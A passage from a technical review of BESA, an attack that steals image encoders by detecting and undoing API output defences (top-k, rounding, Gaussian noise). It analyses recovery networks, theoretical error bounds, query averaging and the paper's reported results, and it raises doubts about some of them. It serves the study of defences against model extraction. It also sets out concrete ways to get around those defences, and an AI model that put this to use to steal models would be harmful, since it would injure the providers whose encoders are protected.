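The case against GANs is also weak, since researchers had already used them to remove perturbations from images. *Defense-GAN* (2018) trains a GAN on clean images and then searches for the random input whose generated image lies closest to the perturbed one. With $G$ now standing for the GAN's generator and $x$ for the perturbed image, the search looks for the $z$ that minimises

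$$\lVert G(z) - x\rVert^2$$

and the generated image $G(z)$ serves as the repaired version. It has the same size as the perturbed image, even though $z$ does not. Another method, APE-GAN, uses a GAN to move perturbed images back towards normal ones. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports defeating APE-GAN in every case and MagNet in more than 99%, by crafting new perturbations against a copy of the defence. Those failures are a reason to distrust both methods against an opponent who adapts, but they have nothing to do with the size of the output.

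A better reason to choose plain regression is that the attacker has an unlimited supply of matched pairs, which is all that regression needs. GANs are also harder to train, and Defense-GAN has to run a new search, with several restarts, for every image. However, Ren and colleagues don't compare their network with an autoencoder or a GAN, so the choice is based on convenience rather than measured accuracy.

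### Which loss should the recovery network minimise?

The training objective left open how to measure the difference between the recovered vector $r$ and the clean vector $c$. Ren and colleagues compare three losses. For a single pair, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = -\frac{r\cdot c}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = \sum_j (r_j-c_j)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}} = \sum_j |r_j-c_j|$$

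The six-number example gives these values:

| Vector compared with the clean one | Cosine similarity | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, before recovery | 0.976 | 0.086 | 0.43 |
| After recovery | 0.994 | 0.024 | 0.26 |

Recovery helped on all three measures, but the best guess differs between them when the clean vector is uncertain. The average of the candidates minimises expected squared error, and the median of each entry minimises expected absolute error. Cosine loss depends only on direction, so the best guess is any vector that points along the average of the candidates after each has been scaled to length 1.

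Cosine loss also doesn't constrain the length of the recovered vector $r$, because doubling every entry of $r$ doesn't change $\mathcal{L}_{\cos}$. This is harmless if the attacker also trains the surrogate encoder with a cosine loss. If the attacker used straight-line distance instead, the surrogate would be trained to match lengths that the recovery network was not trained to get right.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, cosine loss led to the highest surrogate accuracy, followed by squared error and then absolute error. Ren and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity better captures the resemblance between feature vectors. They say squared error beats absolute error because it reduces differences across all dimensions, but absolute error does that too. Squared error probably does better because it penalizes large errors more heavily. Their explanation also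 refers to the vectors of the target and surrogate encoders, not to recovered and clean vectors, so it is unclear whether they changed the loss only in the recovery network. Cosine loss is a reasonable default for an attacker, but two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, especially as earlier experiments on encoder stealing disagreed about which distance works best.

### How accurate are the detectors?

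Ren and colleagues tested the detectors on another 128 shadow encoders protected by the different defences. Accuracy was above 98% for all three contrastive algorithms they tried, particularly on simple image sets such as MNIST, and slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They give the figure as over 99% in the paper's introduction. The detectors identified top-k and noise almost perfectly. The detector for the defence in use usually gave a confidence score above 90%.

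These figures are believable because the task is easy. As Ren and colleagues point out, zeros reveal top-k and short decimals reveal rounding. A few lines of code could recognise either without any training. Noise is harder to recognise, but many image encoders end with a step that removes negative numbers, so negative entries in their output would reveal it. An attacker could also send the same image twice. If the two vectors differ, the provider is adding fresh noise to each answer.

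The test also used only encoders that the same team had built for the same experiment, although all 128 were new to the detectors. A commercial encoder may be far larger and trained on different data, and the paper doesn't test the detectors on one. This hardly matters for detecting top-k and rounding, because the zeros and short decimals they leave look the same whichever encoder produced the vector. It matters more for noise, because a detector must have learned what clean vectors normally look like to recognise noisy ones.

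### What does the preparation cost?

Ren and colleagues used two Nvidia 4090 graphics processors and report these training times, in seconds:

| Dataset | Shadow encoders | Detectors | Recovery networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 210 | 15,326 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 305 | 17,025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 272 | 20,985 |
| SVHN | 62 | 291 | 31,025 |
| ImageNette | 52 | 1,650 | 28,650 |

The recovery networks account for most of the computing time, taking between about 4 hours 15 minutes and 8 hours 37 minutes. That is odd for a design the paper describes as lightweight. By comparison, Liu and colleagues needed about six minutes to train their surrogate of Clarifai's commercial encoder. Recovery can therefore take far more computing time than the theft it supports, though it requires no extra paid queries.

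It is unclear from the table whether each time covers one network, all the networks for one defence, or everything. The shadow encoder figures are very unlikely to be totals, because 13 seconds for 128 encoders would mean a tenth of a second each. If they are times per encoder, the whole pool took about 28 minutes on MNIST and 2 hours 12 minutes on SVHN, the house-number photographs. Even 13 seconds is very short for pre-training an encoder, so the figure might instead cover a single pass through the images. The recovery times, which are the largest entries, are also ambiguous. If each is for one defence, covering all three would take roughly 13 to 26 hours.

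The accompanying text is also unclear. It mentions four datasets, while the table lists five, and it doesn't specify how many more shadow encoders SVHN needs. The safest reading is that the preparation takes between several hours and a few days on two consumer graphics processors, which a single determined attacker could manage.

The attacker does this work in advance and may not have to repeat it for each theft. Ren and colleagues point out that the trained detectors and recovery networks can be reused against other target encoders, and that running them adds almost no time to an attack. The new target must return vectors of the same length, however. Otherwise, the attacker would have to train new recovery networks, and probably new shadow encoders as well.

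## How much of a clean vector can be recovered in principle?

A recovery network estimates the clean vector from the returned one. If several clean vectors could have led to the same returned vector, the attacker can't tell which of them the encoder computed, whatever network they use. How much this limits recovery depends on the perturbation and on what the attacker knows about clean vectors in general.

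### The best possible guess

Suppose that, given a returned entry, the clean value is 0.2 with probability 3/4 and 0.6 with probability 1/4. Guessing 0.2 gives an expected squared error of 0.04. Guessing the posterior mean, which is the probability-weighted average of the two values, 0.3, gives the lowest possible error, 0.03, even though the clean value is never 0.3.

The same holds for whole vectors. Let $c$ be the clean vector, $v$ the returned one, and $\mu(v) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid v]$ the posterior mean. For any guess $r$,

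$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert r - c\rVert^2 \mid v\big] = \lVert r - \mu(v)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert c - \mu(v)\rVert^2 \mid v\big]$$

The attacker can make the first term zero by guessing $\mu(v)$. The second term measures how widely the possible clean vectors spread around their average, and no guess can reduce it.

Tang and colleagues turned this result into an attack on classifiers. Their Bayes Attack lists every possible clean output next to its perturbed version, finds the clean outputs whose perturbed versions match the returned one, and averages them. Nobody could build the full list, so they tested a partial one with a million pairs, made by drawing 20 random variations of each of the target's 50,000 true clean outputs. A real attacker doesn't have those outputs, so this is better understood as a stress test for defences than as a practical attack.

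Listing every possible vector is infeasible for encoders. Even if each of 512 entries could take only ten values, there would be $10^{512}$ possible vectors. A neural network can learn from examples instead, and Tang and colleagues describe earlier recovery networks as approximations of the posterior mean. BESA's network also approximates the posterior mean if the attacker trains it with squared error, but it learns the mean for the shadow encoders, which may differ from the mean for the target.

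### A lower bound on the error

Tang and colleagues also proved that recovery must leave a certain amount of error, whatever method the attacker uses:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde Y - Y\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\Big)$$

This formula is for classifiers. With $N$ queries and $C$ classes, the attacker has $NC$ numbers to recover. $Y$ contains all the clean outputs, $\hat Y$ the returned outputs and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's guesses. The left side is the expected squared error summed over all $NC$ numbers, and $e \approx 2.718$.

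The remaining symbol, $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$, is the conditional entropy. It measures how uncertain the clean outputs remain for someone who has seen the returned ones:

$$h(Y \mid \hat Y) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(Y \mid \hat Y)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the clean outputs given the returned ones. For a single number that could lie anywhere in an interval of width $w$ with equal probability, the entropy is $\ln w$. Halving the interval lowers the entropy by 0.69 and divides the bound by four.

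The proof starts from the posterior mean, whose error equals the sum of the variances that remain after the attacker sees $\hat Y$. This sum is at least $NC$ times the geometric mean of the variances along the independent directions of uncertainty. For a given set of variances, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so high entropy requires large variances.

The bound is exact when the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, but it can be very loose otherwise. If two numbers have remaining variances of 1 and 0.01, the true error is 1.01, but the bound only guarantees that it is at least 0.2.

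The proof doesn't require the outputs to be class probabilities, so it also works for encoders, with $C$ replaced by the number of entries in a feature vector. However, the bound drops to zero whenever the attacker knows any part of the clean output exactly, because the entropy is then minus infinity. This happens with top-k, which returns the largest entries unchanged. It even happens with Tang and colleagues' own classifiers, since class probabilities add up to one and the last can be calculated from the others. Applying the bound only to the numbers that are really uncertain fixes this.

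The entropy must also account for everything the attacker knows, including the images. Nobody has measured this entropy for a commercial encoder, and Tang and colleagues used the bound to design a defence, not to calculate an error. Simple models of feature vectors are more helpful for judging how much of a clean vector an attacker can recover.

### Gaussian noise on a single entry

Take one entry of a feature vector, and suppose its clean value varies from image to image with an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$. The provider adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the clean values also follow a bell curve, the posterior mean and its expected squared error are

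$$\mu(v) = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,v, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

With a clean variance of 1 and BESA's default noise variance of 0.2, the best guess is the returned entry divided by 1.2. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.2 to 0.167, so an ideal recovery network removes only a sixth of the error.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2010) note in *Estimation in Gaussian Noise* that no distribution with the same variance is harder to estimate than a bell curve, which makes it the worst case for the attacker. Their formula for a value that is equally likely to be 1 or −1 gives an error of about 0.04 with the same noise. The error is this low because the attacker usually only needs to get the sign right. Feature vectors probably lie between these two cases. For example, many encoders never output negative numbers, so an attacker can safely set any negative entry in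 the returned vector to zero.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the clean entries:

| Variance of clean entry | Factor applied to returned entry | Error before | Error after | Error after, as share of clean variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.992 | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.2 | 0.0095 | 95% |

A large drop in squared error is weak evidence that recovery has worked. In the last row, the error falls by 95% because the network outputs almost zero every time, but nearly all the information about the clean entry is still missing.

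Ren and colleagues don't give the size of their clean entries, so it is unclear which row describes their tests. Evidence from other encoders is mixed. Dziedzic and colleagues measured an average distance of 34.1 between the vectors of two CIFAR-10 encoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If those vectors had 512 entries, as is usual for the architecture they list, the variance of an entry was probably about 1. The entries of Liu and colleagues' encoders must have been much smaller, because rounding them to one decimal lowered customers' accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

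If all entries have the same variance, the ideal network shrinks the whole vector by the same factor. This changes the vector's length but not its direction, so its cosine similarity to the clean vector stays the same, and a surrogate trained with a cosine loss would gain nothing from the shrinking.

### What the other entries reveal

To do better, the attacker has to use relationships between entries. Suppose three entries of a clean vector are always equal, and the API returns 1.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The best simple guess for each is their average, 0.9, which has a third of the noise variance of a single entry.

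A more realistic encoder might return 512 entries that vary in only 32 independent ways. Its clean vectors then lie in a 32-dimensional subspace, a flat slice of the 512-dimensional space. If the attacker knows the subspace, they can replace each returned vector with the nearest point in it. With $P$ for this projection and $z$ for the noise,

$$P v = P(c + z) = c + P z, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pz\rVert^2 = 32\,\sigma^2$$

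Projection leaves the clean vector unchanged because it already lies in the subspace. The total squared size of the noise falls by 94%, from $512 \times 0.2 = 102.4$ to $32 \times 0.2 = 6.4$, which lowers the mean squared error per entry from 0.2 to 0.0125. If the clean entries have an average variance of 1, cosine similarity to the clean vector rises from about 0.91 to 0.99.

How much of a clean vector a network can recover therefore depends mostly on how strongly the vector's entries are related. The network can remove a sixth of the error when the entries are independent, and nearly all of it when the 512-entry vectors lie in a 32-dimensional subspace. Real feature vectors won't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but a network with nonlinear layers can also learn a curved surface.

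The attacker has to find the subspace, and shadow encoders may not share the target's. An attacker could instead estimate it from the returned vectors alone, using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Noise of equal strength on every entry adds the same variance in all directions, so the directions in which thousands of returned vectors vary most are likely to be those of the clean vectors. Ren and colleagues don't compare BESA with this simpler approach.

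### Training the surrogate already removes noise

An attacker who skips recovery may still end up with a clean surrogate. As shown earlier, noise that averages to zero adds only a constant to the expected squared loss, so the same surrogate minimizes the loss with or without the noise.

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) used this fact to train networks that remove noise from photographs. Such networks normally learn from pairs of noisy and clean photographs, but *Noise2Noise* replaced each clean photograph with a second noisy version. A network trained this way scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 31.63 for one trained with clean photographs.

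An encoder thief faces a similar problem, because the surrogate model receives a clean image and has to predict a noisy vector. It can't predict the noise, so with enough images its best prediction is the clean vector. The surrogate's output is then a recovered vector. Tang and colleagues point out that their analysis covers such attacks, which have no separate recovery step.

So what does a recovery network add? If the noise averages zero, it mainly saves queries. Consider a surrogate simplified to a linear model with $p$ adjustable weights for each output entry. After training on $N$ images, the average error caused by noise is about

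$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{N}$$

With 500 weights, 5,000 images and a noise variance of 0.2, the error is 0.02. If projection first reduces the variance to 0.0125, the error drops to 0.00125. Without recovery, the attacker would need 80,000 images, 16 times as many, to reach the same error. Recovery may save fewer images in practice, because a surrogate also makes mistakes on images unlike those it has seen, and cleaner vectors don't prevent these.

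Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, found the same trade-off in a much more general setting, though for models that return a single number. When independent noise is strong enough to matter, the error of the best thief shrinks roughly like

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

where $n$ is the number of queries, $d$ is the number of values in each input, and $\alpha$ describes how smooth the model is. The noise variance and the number of queries appear only as a ratio, so 16 times as much noise requires 16 times as many queries. The formula describes the hardest possible models and can't predict actual query numbers. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and with $\alpha = 1$, halving the error would take more than $10^{460}$ times as many queries. Real surrogates learn much faster than that.

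Evidence from encoders fits the argument. Dziedzic and colleagues tested zero-centred noise against a thief who trained with mean squared error. Noise with a variance of 16, 80 times BESA's default, lowered the surrogate's accuracy only from 66.3% to 63.4%, so a perfect recovery network could have restored about three points. If recovery restores much more than this against zero-centred noise in other experiments, the likely reasons are that the clean vectors have smaller entries or that the thief trains with fewer images or a different loss.

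### When the noise doesn't average out

Extra queries don't help against a biased perturbation, one whose average is not zero. If the returned vectors are off by $b$ on average, the surrogate learns $c + b$ however many images the attacker sends. Wang and colleagues proved this for a constant shift against one common learning method. Crafted poisoning is also biased, because the provider chooses its direction.

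Even harmless-looking processing can introduce a bias. Lehtinen and colleagues warn that cutting off extreme values, or applying other nonlinear functions to noisy data, changes the average. Suppose a provider adds noise of variance 0.2 and then sets negative results to zero, perhaps to make the vectors look normal. An entry with a clean value of zero now comes back as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, z)\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.18$$

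on average, and a surrogate trained with squared loss would learn 0.18 instead of 0. A recovery network trained on the same processing could learn to correct this. Against biased perturbations, then, recovery can achieve something that no number of extra queries would.

Zero-mean noise can also cancel slowly if the errors in successive answers are correlated. Wang and colleagues analysed noise whose correlation between answers $k$ queries apart falls off like $k^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Over $n$ queries, this noise adds an error of about $\sigma^2 n^{-\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 0.2$ and 5,000 queries, $n^{-\gamma}$ is 0.18, compared with 0.0002 for the $1/n$ of ordinary averaging. A network that processes each vector separately, like BESA's, can't detect this correlation.

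The choice of loss makes little difference for some kinds of noise. With absolute error, the surrogate learns a median, which equals the mean for Gaussian noise. With cosine loss, it learns an average direction, which is also correct if the noise is equally strong in every direction, since the noise then pushes the vector to either side equally often. Lopsided noise would bias the result under both losses. Cont-Steal's loss is harder to analyse because it compares each vector with noisy vectors of other images, and the noise no longer separates into a constant term.

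The most practical problem is a shortage of images. StolenEncoder reuses one stored answer per image, so the surrogate is trained on the same noise in every round. For 5,000 images and vectors of 512 entries, the stored answers contain about 2.6 million numbers. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, enough to memorise all of them, including the noise. Training on altered copies of the images and stopping early reduce this risk, but a thief who can make only a limited number of queries has good reason to clean the vectors before training.

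### Averaging repeated answers

If the provider draws fresh noise for every answer, the attacker can send the same image several times and average the results. For $m$ answers with independent noise $z_1, \dots, z_m$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\Big) = \frac{1}{m^2}\,(m\,\sigma^2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Averaging $m$ answers with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/m$, because the noise variances add up to $m\sigma^2$ and dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$. Averaging four answers reduces a variance of 0.2 to 0.05, and 16 answers reduce it to 0.0125. Projecting onto 32 dimensions achieves the same reduction as 16 answers, but averaging requires no knowledge of the encoder.

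The attacker can combine averaging with the posterior mean. Guo and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratios add up when someone observes the same value several times with independent Gaussian noise. For a clean variance of 1, one answer has a ratio of 5 and 16 answers have a ratio of 80. The posterior mean of the 16 answers then has an error of $1/(1+80)$, or 0.0123, which is only slightly lower than the plain average's error of 0.0125.

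Tang and colleagues leave random perturbations out of their analysis because an attacker with unlimited queries can simply average away the randomness, leaving only the perturbation's average effect. Real attackers, however, pay for queries. At the price Liu and colleagues paid for Clarifai's encoder, sending each of their 5,000 images 16 times would have cost $256 instead of $16.

An attacker's money is usually better spent on new images than on repeat queries. Lehtinen and colleagues tested a similar trade-off with a fixed budget of 2,000 noisy photographs, and found that two noisy versions of each of 1,000 scenes gave better results than 20 versions of each of 100. Sending 80,000 different images reduces the effect of noise about as much as sending 5,000 images 16 times each, and also exposes the surrogate to more of the encoder's behaviour. Repetition makes sense mainly for an attacker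 who has run out of suitable images.

A provider can prevent averaging by always adding the same noise to the same image. Deterministic perturbations such as rounding, top-k and ModelGuard-S (Tang et al.) already do this.

### Rounding

When an API rounds to one decimal, the step between possible answers is $\Delta = 0.1$. An entry returned as 0.8 must have had a clean value between 0.75 and 0.85, so the error is never more than $\Delta/2$, or 0.05. If every value in this interval is equally likely, the average squared error is

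$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} u^2\,du = \frac{\Delta^2}{12} \approx 0.00083$$

Rounding to one decimal leaves an error 240 times smaller than a noise variance of 0.2, and 15 times smaller than the noise variance that remains after projection. With two decimals, the error is another 100 times smaller. Tang and colleagues' bound gives $\Delta^2/(2\pi e)$, or about 0.00059, for one decimal. This is slightly too low because the remaining uncertainty is uniform, not Gaussian.

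If all values in the interval are equally likely, the posterior mean is the middle of the interval, which is what the API returned. A recovery network can improve on that value only by using related entries or an uneven distribution of values within the interval. For example, if an encoder never outputs negative numbers, a returned 0.0 means that the clean value was between 0 and 0.05, so about 0.02 is a better guess than 0.

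The error never exceeds 0.05, but it can be small even when the original values are completely lost. Entries around 0.03 all become zero, for example, yet the squared error is only about 0.0009 per entry.

If the rounding step is small compared with the entries, rounding errors largely cancel during training, much as random noise does. For example, two similar photographs may have clean values of 0.74 and 0.76, which the API rounds to 0.7 and 0.8. The surrogate can't easily reproduce such jumps and settles on a value in between. This fits the small losses in Liu and colleagues' attack, which left little for recovery to restore, and the same should hold elsewhere when entries are of ordinary size. Ren and colleagues don't report how many decimals they kept, so the strength of their rounding is unknown.

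### Top-k

Top-k leaves the $k$ entries largest in absolute value intact, so the attacker only has to recover the deleted ones. Let $t$ be the smallest absolute value among the kept entries. Every deleted entry must lie between $-t$ and $t$, or the API would have kept it. In the earlier six-number example, the API returned (0.82, −0.47, 0, 0, −0.91, 0), so $t$ is 0.47. The three deleted entries were 0.13, 0.04 and 0.26, all within that range.

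This limit is much looser than the one for rounding. If a deleted entry is equally likely to take any value between $-t$ and $t$, its average is zero and its expected squared error is $t^2/3$, or 0.074 in the example. The API already returned zero, so again an attacker can't improve the estimate by looking at one entry at a time.

An attacker can recover more if the encoder has no negative outputs. A deleted entry then lies between 0 and $t$, and if values are uniformly distributed, guessing $t/2$ instead of 0 reduces the expected squared error by three quarters, from $t^2/3$ to $t^2/12$. The real gain would be smaller, since small values are usually more common than large ones.

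Any further recovery has to come from correlation with the kept entries. Suppose a deleted entry and a kept one each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. Ignoring the limit $t$, the best linear guess is $\rho$ times the kept entry, with a mean squared error of $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the error, and 0.9 removes 81%.

If clean vectors have enough structure, the attacker can recover every deleted entry. Suppose again that the 512-entry vectors lie in a known 32-dimensional subspace. Each clean vector is then $c = Ua$, where $U$ is a known $512 \times 32$ matrix and $a$ is a list of 32 unknown numbers. Each kept entry gives one exact equation for $a$. If the API keeps 50 entries, the attacker has 50 equations for 32 unknowns and can normally solve for $a$, then calculate all 462 deleted entries without error. If the API keeps only ten, there are too few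 equations to determine the whole vector. Real vectors only come close to such a subspace, so the recovered entries would be approximate, and small deviations could cause large errors when the kept entries barely outnumber the unknowns.

Averaging during training can't replace recovery here, because top-k always moves entries towards zero. But an attacker could account for the deleted entries in the surrogate's loss, by penalising the surrogate whenever its output for a deleted entry falls outside the range from $-t$ to $t$. This requires no shadow encoders or recovery network, but Ren and colleagues don't test it. Lehtinen and colleagues used a simpler loss for photographs with randomly missing pixels. They left those pixels out, and got results as good as with complete photographs. Leaving out deleted entries would be a mistake with top-k, because the surrogate would be trained on each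 entry only when it was large.

The entries that top-k removes are easiest to recover when many others remain, but the thief then needs them least. When Liu and colleagues kept only ten of 512 entries, the thief lost enough accuracy to make recovery worthwhile, but a recovery network would have had to infer the other 502 from those ten.

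## How much accuracy does recovery restore against each defence?

When Ren and colleagues tested BESA, recovery raised surrogate accuracy by an average of 11 to 13 percentage points on four of their five image datasets, and the average was nearly the same for every defence. In theory, recovery should have helped little against rounding and more against noise and top-k.

### The experiment

Ren and colleagues trained target encoders on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNette (larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes). They name no separate downstream task, so accuracy presumably refers to classifying images from the same dataset they trained the target on.

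The target encoders used two architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-34, and were trained with three contrastive learning algorithms, SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. The results table lists one number per case without the algorithm behind it, though the algorithm can affect surrogate accuracy. When Liu and colleagues stole two versions of their STL10 encoder, surrogate accuracy was 74.57% for the SimCLR version and 83.50% for the MoCo version. For their other two encoders, the difference was under three percentage points.

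The three base attacks were StolenEncoder, Cont-Steal and plain matching, which Ren and colleagues take from SSLGuard, a 2022 paper on watermarking encoders. Each attack ran with and without BESA against top-k, rounding, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2, and each pair of these defences. Every figure is an average of ten runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

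### Results for single defences

These are the results for StolenEncoder, with surrogate accuracy before and after adding BESA:

| Dataset | Top-k | Rounding | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.39% → 98.24% | 85.46% → 97.68% | 83.59% → 97.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.49% → 97.55% | 84.25% → 94.18% | 83.98% → 95.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.55% → 76.12% | 64.57% → 77.23% | 62.33% → 78.59% |
| SVHN | 61.24% → 69.25% | 60.87% → 70.11% | 62.45% → 68.82% |
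| ImageNette | 69.42% → 74.25% | 67.21% → 72.13% | 68.11% → 75.66% |

The gains are largest on CIFAR-10, at 13 to 16 points, and smallest on ImageNette, at 5 to 8. Points are slightly misleading here, because a surrogate that already scores 84% has less room to improve than one that scores 62%. Under noise, BESA removed 83% of the surrogate's errors on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10, 24% on ImageNette and 17% on SVHN. By this measure, recovery worked very well on simple grey images and only moderately on colour photographs.

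This may be because the vectors of simple images vary in fewer independent ways, which would let a recovery network infer more from the entries that survive. Or digits may be so easy to tell apart that a roughly repaired vector is enough to classify them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measures only final accuracy and not how close the recovered vectors came to the clean ones.

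The gain from recovery also depended on the attack. On the four small-image datasets (all except ImageNette), BESA added an average of 14.6 points to plain matching, 11.3 to StolenEncoder and 8.8 to Cont-Steal. This order comes entirely from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where plain matching started far behind the other attacks. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, plain matching gained least, so the averages don't show that recovery generally helps weak attacks most.

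For an attacker using plain matching, adding BESA raised accuracy more than switching to Cont-Steal without recovery, against all three single defences and on all four small-image collections. Under rounding on MNIST, for example, accuracy rose from 72.67% to 96.23% with BESA and to 88.44% with Cont-Steal. BESA also needs no extra queries, unlike Cont-Steal.

### Results by type of defence

Averaging over the three attacks and the four small-image collections gives the following:

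| Defence | Without BESA | With BESA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 73.7% | 85.3% | 11.6 |
| Rounding | 72.6% | 84.3% | 11.6 |
| Noise | 72.6% | 84.0% | 11.4 |
| Rounding and noise | 69.7% | 82.3% | 12.6 |
| Rounding and top-k | 69.8% | 82.5% | 12.7 |
| Noise and top-k | 70.1% | 82.0% | 11.9 |

Surrogate accuracy was higher with recovery in all 72 comparisons behind this table, by 5.14 to 24.63 points. If the figures are right, recovery reliably helps against defences that the attacker has trained for.

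It is strange, however, that the type of defence makes so little difference, given how differently the three change a vector.

Equal gains would make sense if every defence reduced the surrogate to the same accuracy and BESA restored it to the same higher level. The CIFAR-10 results somewhat fit this pattern, since accuracy without BESA was between 60.91% and 66.15% for all 18 combinations of attack and defence. These similar accuracies could come from the surrogate's pre-training, because Ren and colleagues trained it with SimCLR before the theft began. If it already scored about 60% then, it learned almost nothing from the perturbed vectors. But they don't report its accuracy before the theft, and this explanation fits MNIST poorly, where accuracy without BESA ranges from 70% to 91%.

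Another possibility is that the recovery network helps the surrogate in some way besides undoing the perturbation. It might put the entries on a more convenient scale or smooth away details that the surrogate can't learn anyway. In that case, it would help by a similar amount whatever the provider had done to the vectors. To test this, one could pass clean vectors through the recovery network and check whether the surrogate improves. BESA doesn't do this in normal use, because vectors that the detectors judge to be clean skip the network.

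### Combined defences

A provider can combine two defences by applying both to the same vector or by switching between them between queries. Ren and colleagues don't make clear which they tested. They present the combinations as stronger protection than a single defence, but their reason for checking every vector is that a provider may change its defence from one query to the next.

Switching is the easier case for BESA because each vector carries one perturbation, which the detectors can identify and the matching recovery network can repair. If the detectors misclassify 2% of the vectors, a surrogate trained on thousands of them will lose little accuracy.

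Applying both defences at once is harder, since BESA uses only one recovery network per vector. Which network it picks depends on the order in which the provider made the changes. Take the invented six-number vector from earlier, (0.82, −0.47, 0.13, 0.04, −0.91, 0.26), with the same random noise as before:

| Order | Returned vector |
|---|---|
| Noise, then top-k | (1.13, −0.59, 0, 0, −0.82, 0) |
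| Top-k, then noise | (1.13, −0.59, −0.58, 0.44, −0.82, −0.27) |

In the first row, the zeros reveal top-k. The top-k network will estimate the missing entries, but it was trained on examples in which the surviving entries were correct, and here they are noisy. In the second row, noise has covered the zeros, so the attack will probably select the noise network, which doesn't account for the three entries the provider deleted. Rounding after noise causes a similar problem, because the short decimals indicate rounding while most of the damage comes from the noise.

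The results suggest that Ren and colleagues applied both defences at once. If a provider switches between two defences, the surrogate's accuracy should normally be between its accuracies under each alone. Without BESA, it was below both in 33 of the 36 small-image cases, and all three exceptions were StolenEncoder on SVHN.

With BESA, surrogates were about two points less accurate on average against combined defences than against single ones, a surprisingly small drop given that the attack undoes only one of the two changes. The paper doesn't mention training any networks on the combinations. It concludes from these accuracy results that the detectors identify mixed defences reliably, although surrogate accuracy doesn't measure which defences they identified.

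Combining defences worked best for the provider on ImageNette. Plain matching reached between 68% and 71% accuracy against one defence and about 56% against two. BESA raised the accuracy against two defences only to between 60% and 62%, still below what plain matching reached against one defence without recovery. StolenEncoder was more accurate against two defences, at about 64% without recovery and about 71% with it.

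### Why did rounding do so much damage?

If clean vectors are at least as good for training as recovered ones, a defence must lower accuracy by at least as much as recovery raises it. Recovery from rounding raised StolenEncoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.66 points to 77.23%, so rounding must have lowered it by at least 12.66 points. In Liu and colleagues' earlier tests of the same attack, rounding to one decimal lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

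Rounding could do more harm if the vectors had smaller entries. Some encoders scale every vector to length 1. With 512 entries, a typical entry is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.044$$

Rounding to one decimal turns every entry between −0.05 and 0.05 into zero. If the entries follow a bell curve, about three quarters of them become zero and nearly all the rest become 0.1 or −0.1. This would badly distort the vector, and a recovery network could help substantially by estimating the lost values.

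But noise with a variance of 0.2 would then be overwhelming, at about 100 times the variance of the entries themselves. Larger entries don't solve the problem either. For entries of ordinary size, rounding in steps of $\Delta$ gives a mean squared error of $\Delta^2/12$, so matching the noise would take steps of

$$\Delta = \sqrt{12 \times 0.2} \approx 1.5$$

That is coarser than rounding to whole numbers. Noise can cancel out during training in a way that the error from rounding everything to zero can't, so the two defences could still do equal harm by coincidence, but it would be odd for this to happen across several image collections and attacks.

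A simpler explanation is that RD may not always mean rounding. Ren and colleagues define it as rounding in their list of defences, but expand it as "random dropout" when they introduce the combinations. Random dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero, which can destroy much more information than rounding, so the heavy losses would not be surprising if the RD results came from dropout. At least some of the experiments must have used rounding, since the paper explains that a detector can recognise it by counting decimals. Without released code, it's hard to know which defence the RD column measures.

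The low accuracies on MNIST suggest a third possibility, that the surrogates trained badly. Under rounding, plain matching reached only 72.67%, even though the surrogate was a ResNet-50 with its own pre-training. A linear classifier on raw MNIST pixels gets about 92%, so this surrogate was worse than no encoder. A thief who got this result would suspect the training settings as well as the defence. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for all their surrogates by default. If that rate suited recovered vectors better than perturbed ones, some of the gain from recovery would come from the learning rate.

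### What share of the loss did BESA recover?

The natural way to judge recovery is to ask what share of the accuracy lost to the defence it restores. Write $a_{\text{clean}}$ for surrogate accuracy without any defence, $a_{\text{pert}}$ for accuracy under the defence, and $a_{\text{rec}}$ for accuracy after recovery. The share is

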